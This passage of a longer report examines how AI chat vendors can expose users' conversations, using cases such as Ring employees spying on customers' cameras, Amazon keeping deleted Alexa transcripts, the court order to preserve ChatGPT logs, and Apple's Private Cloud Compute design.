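
Ring's handbook and an agreement that employees signed both prohibited misuse of data. But the company gave no privacy or security training until May 2018, and it had no working technical means of detecting when someone broke these rules.

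### Three months of spying in 2017

Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them his colleagues. He looked for cameras whose names suggested a private room, such as "Master Bedroom" or "Master Bathroom". He did this hundreds of times, often for an hour or more a day.

A co-worker found out and told her supervisor, who said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that all the videos the man watched were of "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him. Because the review was partial, the number of women affected may be higher than 81.

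The supervisor's first answer is understandable. Everyone at Ring could open everything, and the company had set no limit on the accounts an engineer could view, so viewing many of them did not look like a breach of any rule.

In September 2017 Ring began requiring the customer's consent before a customer service agent could watch a video. Hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access, and more incidents followed. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings. The next month a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems to try to access customers' videos. In May an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband.

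Nobody at Ring had noticed the last case in the complaint until a whistleblower reported it to the company in August 2020. A former employee had allegedly given Ring devices to several people, watched their videos without their knowledge, and taken copies with him when he left in September 2019.

Ring learned of each of these incidents because someone reported it. It had no basic measures for detecting improper access before February 2019. The FTC therefore concludes that Ring has "no idea how many instances" there were, and considers it highly likely that many others went undetected.

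### What the 2023 order required

A federal judge signed the settlement on 16 June 2023. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring paid $5.8 million. Security Magazine reports that the FTC later announced more than $5.6 million in refunds to customers. Ring also had to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed for research, and any models it had developed from them, unless deleting a model was technically infeasible.

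The rules on staff access last for 20 years. Ring may let people watch a private recording only for one of these reasons:

- the law requires it
- Ring is investigating suspected illegal activity
- Ring needs the recording to establish or defend its legal rights
- watching it is necessary or appropriate to prevent harm or financial loss
- the user has expressly agreed.

Under the order, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. OpenAI, by contrast, argued in its earlier privacy case that a user had consented by accepting the terms. But the order binds only Ring and sets no rule for AI vendors.

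Each reviewer must attest that they will watch recordings only for the purpose Ring has specified. Ring must limit each person's access to what their job requires, check at least once a year that they still need it, and log each time someone opens a recording. An outside assessor examines the programme after the first year and then every two years, and may not rely mainly on what Ring's managers say.

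The duty to report incidents to the FTC is narrower. It applies only when an incident involves at least ten accounts or when another law requires Ring to notify a government body. It might not cover a case like the one in January 2018, when an employee spied on one colleague.

### Why a camera company's case bears on assistants

Ring and the vendor of a hosted assistant both keep private material from people's homes on their own servers in a form that staff can open, and both have ordinary reasons to open some of it, such as fixing a fault or training software. Their customers cannot tell when somebody has looked.

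Chats may be easier to misuse than video. The Ring employee had only the cameras' names to go by and then had to watch the recordings. An insider who could search chats without restriction could find passages containing a neighbour's name, or words such as "pregnant" or "affair", in seconds. Text is also easier to copy than video.

In 2017, Ring was a fast-growing company with almost no internal controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have controls on staff access that Ring lacked then. The Ring case therefore shows what can happen when access is wide and nobody monitors it, but not how often staff at today's AI vendors misuse chats.

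### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

A brief search of news reports found no case since 2025 of staff or contractors at an AI vendor selling users' chats or reading them for their own purposes. Someone did show several ChatGPT users' prompts to Cox, the reporter who revealed Project Lily, but apparently did so to explain how the work was done.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the best-known insider case at an AI vendor in 2026. An engineer was arrested in October, accused of hiding a recording device in an OpenAI conference room to capture confidential discussions among executives and their visitors. The case did not involve users' data. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more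 tightly.

A case of chat misuse becomes public only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that companies notice one incident in four and that one in five of those becomes public. Each incident then has a 5% chance of becoming public. If ten incidents had happened, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Disclosure can also take a long time. *Former Meta engineer probed over 30,000 private Facebook photos* (The Next Web, April 2026) describes a criminal investigation in London into a man who allegedly wrote a program to extract the pictures while avoiding Meta's internal security checks. Information Age reports that police arrested him in November 2025 and that Meta had dismissed him and referred the case to them. Meta also notified users, according to Sky News' *Former Facebook worker investigated by police over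 download of 30,000 private images* (2026).

Yet the press learned of the case through court documents, and STV News' *Facebook worker faces criminal probe for ‘downloading 30,000 private pictures’* reports that Meta had discovered the suspected breach more than a year before. The FTC's complaint about the Ring employee came almost six years after the spying. Similar cases involving chats in 2025 or 2026 could therefore still be unknown to the public.

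### Meta's exposure of data from employees' computers

Too much access can be dangerous even when nobody intends to misuse it. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Two months later Meta found that anyone at the company could open data the programme had collected.

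Meta exposed 45,000 tables in its data store, according to an internal security notice cited in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The tables included prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and information about employees' performance. One employee said the data also included tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on an internal scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe).

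The people affected were Meta's employees, not users of its assistant. A recording of an employee's screen could also capture user data the employee was working on, though nobody has reported this happening.

More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition in May that mentioned the risk of breaches and unauthorised disclosure. After the exposure, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards set out in its privacy review. So Meta had set standards after examining the privacy risks, but had not checked well enough that the finished system met them.

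As at Ring, an employee reported the problem. While still investigating, Meta said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It paused the programme. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not permanently cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned.

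### What a background check covers

A background check before hiring typically confirms a person's identity, past jobs and qualifications, and looks for criminal convictions where the law allows. Some employers also check for serious debts, which could make a person easier to bribe. The employer can then reject someone who has lied about their history or has already been caught stealing data.

A background check at hiring cannot reveal an offence that the person has not yet committed or that nobody discovered. In its account of the Ring employee, the FTC mentions no earlier misconduct that a check could have found. A check also goes out of date, because an employee may later get into debt, go through a bitter divorce or be offered money for someone's records.

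The Ring order requires training and a signed promise from reviewers, but no background checks. Most of its rules on staff cover what they can open and whether Ring records it. When AI vendors describe human review, they likewise tend to explain who may read chats and why. Business customers can learn more about hiring checks from audit reports.

### Limiting what each person can open

Role-based access lets staff open only the data their jobs require. With that limit, Ring's floodlight engineer could have opened some outdoor recordings and nothing else. OpenAI's four permitted reasons for opening a chat and Anthropic's rule about designated safety staff are limits of this kind.

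A role can still be very broad. Hundreds of contractors on Project Lily were allowed to read ChatGPT prompts for the purpose of "improving models". The risk also depends on how people can reach the data. Project Lily's reviewers do not see usernames, but Ring's staff could search by email address, which would let someone look up an ex-partner.

Staff also tend to keep access after they stop needing it. An engineer who moves to another team may keep the old permissions for months. The Ring order requires a check at least every 12 months, so an unnecessary permission could remain for almost a year.

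Time-limited approval closes most of that gap. Engineers have no access to users' chats by default. To investigate a fault, an engineer asks to open one account, gives a reason, and gets access that ends automatically after, say, two hours. An insider can still misuse those two hours, but has to invent a reason for each new account, and the false reasons stay on record.

A company can also require staff to get consent from a colleague or the customer before opening customer data. Ring began requiring customers' consent for most staff access in February 2019, and a customer who has not asked for help has an obvious reason to refuse.

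Requiring the user's consent would suit an assistant's support desk well, since the user is already in touch with the vendor and can agree to let someone see the faulty conversation. It would not suit an abuse investigation, because a user suspected of planning a crime could refuse. A colleague would have to approve access instead, and colleagues can approve requests out of habit. The Ring supervisor who called the spying "normal" might well have approved it if asked.

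### Logs and the people who read them

An access log records who opened which user's data and when. It does not prevent the first misuse, but it can help the company end later misuse sooner and identify which users to notify. Because Ring had no such log, it could not work out how many customers its staff had watched.

Someone has to review the log, and simply counting the records that each person opens may not reveal much. This invented example covers three members of a support team over one week:

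| Member of staff | Chats opened | Chats linked to a support request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 44 |
| B | 61 | 59 |
| C | 47 | 6 |

B opened the most chats but had a reason for nearly all of them. C's total looks ordinary, but 41 of those chats had no connection to anyone who had asked for help. A reviewer can see the difference only if the system records each access and the reason for it. Software can compare the two every day and pass unusual cases to a person.

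A log also has to cover every way of reaching the data. The former Meta engineer allegedly wrote a program to get around internal checks, and Ring's contractor built a separate route into its systems. If a company logs only activity in its official support tool, it will miss people who avoid that tool. Staff should also not be able to edit the log of their own activity.

OpenAI's statement that it logs access to users' content is therefore only partly reassuring. The log's value depends on how often OpenAI reviews it, whether it covers contractors working through other companies, and what OpenAI tells users when it finds misuse.

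### When another company employs the reviewers

Vendors often hire reviewers through outsourcing firms, as Meta did with Sama. The vendor may then never interview the people who read its users' chats. It has to pass its duties on by contract, requiring the firm to check and train its staff, restrict their access and report incidents.

The Ring order requires Ring to choose service providers that can protect customers' data, and to bind them by contract to maintain suitable safeguards. In 2017, Ring's contractors in Ukraine had the same unrestricted access as its own employees.

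Meta told Fortune in 2025 that AI contractors who misuse personal information or share it without authorisation break its data policies, and that it would "take appropriate action". Such a rule lets the company punish misuse after finding it, but Ring's handbook also prohibited misuse and did not stop its employee.

The vendor can keep the data on its own systems, block downloads and log what each outside reviewer opens. It has less control over the room where the reviewer works. If someone there photographs the screen with a phone, the log shows only that the reviewer opened an assigned chat.

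Confidentiality agreements discourage reviewers from passing on users' secrets, but a badly written one can also discourage them from reporting a colleague. Ring found out about its incidents only through such reports, so a vendor needs to give contractors a safe way to make them.

### Why reducing access matters more than better screening

If one insider in 1,000 would misuse access to users' chats and 5,000 people have that access, an average of five would misuse it. Screening that catches 40% of such people before they start would lower that average to three. If the vendor instead cut the number of people with access to 200, the average would fall to 0.2 without any screening.

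The table's last column gives the chance that at least one such person has access. For 5,000 unscreened people, it is 1 − 0.999^5,000.

| People with access | Screening catches | Expected number who would misuse it | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 5 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 40% | 3 | 95% |
| 200 | None | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 40% | 0.12 | 11% |

Screening alone would have to catch 96% of potential offenders to do as well as cutting the number of people with access from 5,000 to 200. The one in 1,000 and the 40% are assumptions, but the 96% does not depend on the first. If one person in 500 would misuse access, every expected number in the table would double and screening would still have to catch 96%.

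Such a high rate is hard to achieve because potential offenders are rare. Suppose the screening that catches 40% of them also rejects 5% of honest people. Among 5,000 candidates, it would reject two of the five potential offenders and about 250 honest people, so more than 99% of those rejected would be honest. A stricter test might catch more offenders but would reject more honest people, and a vendor that needs reviewers quickly has a reason to choose a looser one.

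The calculation treats the 200 as a random sample of the 5,000. That may be too optimistic, because someone who wants to read other people's chats has a reason to apply for one of the 200 jobs. Screening the 200 is therefore still worthwhile, and it costs less than screening 5,000. The 200 would also have to do the necessary reading that 5,000 people used to share, so the vendor would need to review fewer chats or automate more of the work.

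The number of staff with access also doesn't show how much data each of them can open. The Ring employee was one man, but he reached the cameras of at least 81 women because the system let him search every camera. If he had needed a customer's request to open each account, he might have misused a few requests, but he could not have searched for cameras in bedrooms.

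## Promises to delete and limits on use: the Alexa order, changed terms and a court order

A vendor can restrict what its staff may open and still keep a chat longer than the user expects, or find a new use for it. Suppose the woman who asked about her tablets and her court hearing deletes that conversation, and a year later learns that the vendor still has it. To her this looks like a broken promise, but there are other possible explanations:

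| Why the vendor still has the chat | Has it broken a promise? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| It said it would delete the chat and did not | Yes | Complain to a regulator or sue |
| It changed its terms | Not if it told her clearly and left her older chats alone | Refuse, if the vendor offers a choice, or leave |
| A court ordered it to keep the chat | No | Very little, because the vendor has to obey |

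### What Amazon kept after parents pressed "delete"

On 31 May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so what follows is the government's account.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names and birth dates. When a child spoke to Alexa, Amazon saved a sound recording and a written transcript, and by default it kept both indefinitely.

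Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, deleting a recording erased only the audio. Amazon kept the transcript in another data store and could still use it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen, so nothing there suggested that Amazon still had a copy.

Amazon also kept some users' location data after they had asked the company to delete it. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and recorded it as fixed in October, but found in April 2019 that it was not. It took corrective action in September 2019 but kept finding more deletion errors until early 2022.

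The failures to delete location data look more like poor record-keeping than a plan to deceive. Amazon had copies in secondary data stores that users' deletion requests did not reach, and its employees regularly used those copies to improve Alexa. Keeping the transcripts is harder to excuse, because the government describes it as Amazon's normal practice.

Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need for that access.

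### Why Amazon wanted the recordings

Amazon said it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to their commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government answered that responding to a command takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever.

The third reason was commercial. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so the recordings helped Amazon teach Alexa to understand children. The FTC, which investigated the case, told other companies not to promise privacy while secretly using customers' data to train their algorithms.

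Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to children's privacy with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used Alexa. The second point is a reasonable defence of keeping recordings nobody had asked Amazon to delete, but it does not explain why the company kept transcripts of recordings that parents had deleted.

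Parents could not have discovered this themselves because they could not see Amazon's internal data stores, but a regulator can demand a company's records. In September 2019, about two months after receiving the FTC's first formal demand, Amazon began letting users have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months. The timing suggests that the investigation had an effect, though Amazon may have been planning the feature anyway.

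### The $25 million penalty and the order

A federal court approved the settlement in July 2023, and Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. That was about 35 minutes of revenue, based on the complaint's figure of more than $380 billion a year. The settlement's rules may matter more than the penalty.

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, requires Amazon to delete both the audio and the transcript of a recording when a user asks. Amazon must also delete the personal information in a child's profile after 18 months without use, unless a parent asks to keep it. The order also covers any comparable service that replaces Alexa.

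Under the Alexa order, Amazon may not use deleted data to create or improve a product, but it may keep using anything it built before it processed the deletion. The FTC's announcement that Amazon could not train its algorithms on such data was therefore true only of later training. A speech model that had already been trained on a child's transcript could stay in service. The Ring settlement was stricter because it also covered some existing models.

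The order also requires a 20-year privacy programme that limits staff access, but the programme covers only location data. For voice recordings, the order forbids Amazon from misleading users about who has access.

### Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI

On 2 November 2024 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The regulator had accused the company of:

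- failing to report the March 2023 fault that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats
- training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis for doing so
- giving people inadequate information in its privacy policy
- having no system for checking users' ages
- not running an information campaign that the regulator had ordered in April 2023.

These accusations concern legal duties more than promises to users, but breaking either is provider misconduct. The regulator also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

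OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, arguing that it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period under investigation (Dataconomy, 2024). That would put the revenue at a little over €750,000. Comparing the fine with Italian revenue makes it look harsher than it does under the GDPR, which sets upper limits on fines by a company's worldwide turnover.

The annulment depended on which country's regulator had the right to act. When a company has its main or only European base in an EU country, that country's regulator normally leads any case about data processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian case opened, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base.

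The Garante sent the Irish regulator the parts of the case about continuing conduct and kept the parts about conduct it considered complete, such as the failure to report the March 2023 fault. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have sent the whole case. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to that opinion, the right to decide a case can move to another regulator at any time before the final decision.

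### Whether anyone can still decide the Italian case

According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the accusations remain unresolved and the Irish regulator will presumably deal with them. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, dispute the court's reasoning and see a gap in enforcement.

OpenAI had 72 hours from 20 March 2023 to report the fault, so the deadline passed before it set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March. The Rome court decided that Italy could not punish the alleged failure to report, but it did not decide that Ireland could. If Ireland also lacks the power, no regulator can rule on the matter, and another foreign company could escape an investigation by opening a European office before the case ends.

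PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. The fine had no practical effect even before the annulment, because the Rome court had suspended it in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). OpenAI guaranteed the full amount while the fine was suspended, and that guarantee has now lapsed.

Companies often challenge large privacy fines in court, sometimes successfully. PPC Land cites an estimate that European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that about €2.8 billion of this has been annulled or is being contested. A company that has been fined may therefore not have paid, and it may have done something wrong even if a court annulled the fine.

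### Claude's training choice in August 2025

A vendor can also change what it does with chats by revising its terms. This is generally lawful if it tells users and applies the change only to future data, but the FTC warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting terms to cover data a company already has could be unfair or deceptive. The effect of a change therefore depends largely on what happens to users who do nothing and whether the new terms cover older chats.

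Until August 2025, Anthropic trained its models on Claude users' chats only if the users had opted in. The new policy allows training unless users opt out, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

Existing users saw a pop-up window about the change. According to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), from India's institute of chartered accountants, it had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who accepted without turning the switch off therefore allowed training. Users could postpone the decision by clicking "Not now", but Anthropic (2025) gave them until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

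Anthropic offered a real choice but designed the window in a way that favoured one answer. A user in a hurry was likely to think the large button just closed a notice, and not realise that pressing it let Anthropic keep their conversations for five years.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so adding one line to a two-year-old chat could make it available for training. Users who refused stayed under the earlier 30-day retention rule. Those who agreed can change their minds, but this affects only later training.

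*Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025) cites model training and safety improvements as the company's reasons for the longer storage. The training reason fits the policy, since a company that trains on chats needs to keep them. The safety reason fits less well, because if Anthropic needed five years of ordinary chats to detect misuse, it would also need them from users who refused training.

### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

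Meta gave its users less choice. On 1 October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. The change took effect on 16 December. Users cannot opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025).

Meta's reason was that the conversations would improve its recommendations. According to PPC Land (2025), they add to signals the company already used, such as likes and the pages people follow. Conversations can show more than likes do, including why someone is interested in a subject and how urgently they need something. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month.

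Meta does not use conversations about some subjects, including health, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, to select advertisements (Meta, 2025). This exclusion protects a user only when Meta's software recognises the subject. A question about fitting a handrail beside a bath may not look like a health question, although it suggests that someone in the house has difficulty moving. The exclusion also does not prevent Meta from storing these conversations.

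Meta introduced the change in most regions. It combines a person's Meta AI conversations on WhatsApp with their other accounts only if the person has linked the accounts in its Accounts Center. Its notice said it would "start to use your AI interactions" after 16 December but did not clearly exempt earlier conversations.

Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Instagram's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Someone who never opens the assistant can therefore appear in Meta's data if a friend asks it for advice about them.

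In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a coalition of 36 privacy, consumer and children's rights groups asked the FTC on 30 October 2025 to investigate the plan and suspend it. Instagram's policy still changed on the planned date.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show advertisements in ChatGPT to signed-in adults in the United States with a free account or Go, its cheapest subscription. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's promise that users' conversations are "protected and never sold to advertisers". Personalisation applies unless users turn it off. OpenAI says it can choose advertisements based on the current conversation and past chats, so conversations from before the change can affect which advertisements users see.

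A vendor can keep a promise not to sell conversations and still use them to choose advertisements. The advertiser supplies the advertisement and the vendor decides which users see it, so the advertiser need not receive any chats. It may still learn something when a user clicks, and a click reveals more when the advertiser can choose a narrower audience. If a vendor let a removal company advertise only to people discussing a separation, the company could infer that anyone who clicked was probably separating from a partner. A customer who then booked a van would also give the company a name and address.

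OpenAI presents advertising as a way to offer ChatGPT to more people at low cost. Search Engine Land points to financial pressure. OpenAI had committed more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, but its yearly revenue was reportedly about $20 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that advertisements could erode trust.

In March, OpenAI reported that few users dismissed the advertisements, which it said had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Both findings come from the company itself and provide little evidence about privacy. People may leave an advertisement on the screen because they have ignored it or do not know that a past conversation helped select it. In May, OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

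OpenAI has since expanded its advertising plans. In a later notice to businesses, it promised more markets, formats and measurement tools, and said it would explore "more native ways" for companies to interact with people inside ChatGPT. None of this breaks the January promise, but a user who accepted advertisements in their first form may find the service quite different a year later without having made another decision.

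### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

From May to September 2025, OpenAI kept conversations that users had deleted, under a court order. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, since an answer that repeats an article could support their case.

On 13 January 2025, The New York Times asked for the data to be preserved. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers on 13 May. Her order, quoted in OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data".

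The Decoder reports that the judge saw a risk that evidence would be deleted, since people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI objected that nothing in the court record justified overriding the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people.

Whether the order affected a user depended on the type of account:

| Account | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? |
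|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| Developers' connections (API) without ZDR | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API connections with ZDR | No |

The court order did not affect connections with zero data retention (ZDR), because they left nothing to preserve as long as the company receiving the prompts honoured the setting. Some inference providers in Moore's experiment did not honour it. The order covered personal accounts whether or not the user paid for a subscription.

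On 3 June, OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to cancel the order. Altman wrote that the company would "fight any demand that compromises our users' privacy" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI still had to comply while it objected. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it, and only for legal purposes.

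Deleted chats disappeared from the user's screen as usual, much as the Alexa transcripts had. Unlike in the Alexa case, OpenAI's deletion rule already made an exception for legal duties, and the company publicly explained what it was keeping and why on 5 June, 23 days after the order.

### What remained after the order ended

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reports that the company could return to its normal deletion rules but had to keep the logs it had already saved.

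In October OpenAI said it would continue to store limited data from April to September 2025. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so one deleted in mid-April could still have been on its servers when the judge issued her order in mid-May.

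Some copies therefore remained after the order ended. A conversation that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, could still have been in OpenAI's legal store months later. Separate storage and access limited to a small team reduce the risk from insiders and thieves, but deleting the chat would have removed it.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine the chats, which is more intrusive than having OpenAI keep them. The newspaper at one point sought to search 120 million. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats after removing details that identified users. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so all of them were older than the preservation order.

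OpenAI fought this order too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) observed that OpenAI's privacy argument had not been succeeding and risked drawing attention to how much data the company stores. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". This is a fair point about conversations that OpenAI chose to keep, but many users want a chat history, which OpenAI can't offer without storing their conversations.

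Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He considered ChatGPT users to have a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls the authorities had secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations from those two years, the sample of 20 million would contain one in 1,000 of them. A person with 700 conversations would then have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.999^700) of having at least one in the sample. The 20 billion figure is an assumption, and a larger total would lower the chance.

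The court's rules keep the conversations from becoming public by restricting who may read them and for what purpose. Removing names also helps, but the text can still contain facts that identify its writer, as with the island vet's memory notes. The lawyers and experts reading the conversations are looking for newspaper articles, so they have little reason to identify users, and they would face penalties for misusing the data.

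### Why courts and police can obtain chats

A vendor that can read a conversation can hand it over when the law requires, even if it encrypts the stored copy. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other and sometimes from outside companies. In US criminal investigations, police generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of private messages, but a subpoena, which is easier to obtain, may be enough for details such as a customer's name and payment records.

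Prosecutors already use chats as evidence. In October 2025 the US Justice Department charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The criminal complaint cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier, and his question to it about whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. The question could bear directly on what happened, but the image is much weaker evidence, since many people ask for pictures of disasters without causing one.

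In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's conversations with Claude did not have the same protection as conversations with a lawyer. The defendant, who was accused of fraud, had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, and investigators found it when they searched his property. The judge noted that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative, so a court might treat work done at a lawyer's direction differently.

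The woman with the hearing on Thursday could face the same problem. If her hearing were about a road accident, the other side might ask for her messages about feeling dizzy, and could ask her for them without involving the vendor.

OpenAI regularly publishes counts of the requests it receives from governments. These counts understate how often chats become evidence, because they leave out civil lawsuits and conversations that police find on a suspect's own phone or computer. The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, since one order in the newspapers' case covered 20 million conversations.

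A vendor cannot hand over a chat that it has fully erased, so a short retention period protects users from disclosure better than a promise to resist in court. However, users who are involved in a lawsuit, or expect one, may have a legal duty to keep relevant messages, and a court can penalise them for deleting a chat that they could have deleted without penalty a year earlier.

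## A design meant to keep the vendor out: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A court can make a vendor hand over conversations because the vendor can read them. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024. It is designed to run AI models on Apple's servers without letting Apple read what users send. PCC handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

The server still has to read the request. Cryptographers can run some calculations on encrypted data, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's early assessment of Apple's plan, noted that this technique could not yet handle large language models. Apple instead relies on a form of confidential computing, in which the hardware should keep out even the machine's operators. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the server's attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies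 the software the server is running.

### A request, step by step

Suppose the woman with the new tablets asks Siri, Apple's assistant, to summarise a long letter from her doctor. If the task goes to PCC, it passes through the following steps, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

1. Her phone asks for available servers and learns of a small group. The computer that picks the group has no information about who she is.
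2. Each server presents a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and an attestation. The attestation contains a hash of the server's software, and any change to the software would change the hash.
3. The phone checks that the hash appears in a public log of Apple's software releases.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can open it. If no server passes, the phone sends nothing.
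5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from PCC. A one-time token shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it.
6. A server decrypts the letter, sends back the summary and deletes the data.

Apple can add releases to the log but cannot remove one without detection. PCC's check covers the software that will handle the letter, while the check in ordinary encryption in transit shows only that the phone has reached the right company.

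If the software fails to delete data from the disk, a second safeguard makes that data unreadable at the next restart. The server encrypts the disk with a random key that it never saves and replaces every time it restarts.

### Apple's five requirements

| Apple's term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards |
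| Enforceable guarantees | Hardware and software enforce the rules, so privacy does not depend on staff following a policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way in, even during an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one person's requests without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it |

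In an ordinary data centre, an engineer can log in to a live server to find a fault, and may copy users' data by accident. PCC servers have no remote login, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Log entries and measurements can leave the machine only if they are of a kind that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. PCC also keeps no archive of requests for employees to search, unlike Ring, whose employees could search customers' stored recordings.

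The rule against targeting limits what an attacker gains from one compromised server. Suppose an attacker secretly controls one server in 1,000 and PCC spreads requests evenly. If someone sends 100 requests, there is about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) that at least one reaches that server. The attacker would catch some requests but could not choose whose. The requests would arrive without the sender's name or internet address, though a doctor's letter included in one might contain the patient's name.

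According to its privacy notice of September 2026, Apple still learns the approximate size of each request and answer, the feature involved and the time taken. Apple says it does not link this information to the user's account.

### What outsiders can inspect, and what they found

Apple promises to publish the software of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out. It publishes the full software only as a finished program, which is much harder to read than the source code programmers write. Apple also provides source code for some security-critical parts, along with a test environment that runs the server software on a Mac, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Researchers who find serious faults can earn between $50,000 and $1 million, AppleInsider reported.

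An independent auditor also examines PCC, and Apple publishes a new report every three months. The audit covers how Apple prepares, verifies and protects the servers, which supports the certificates in step 2. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

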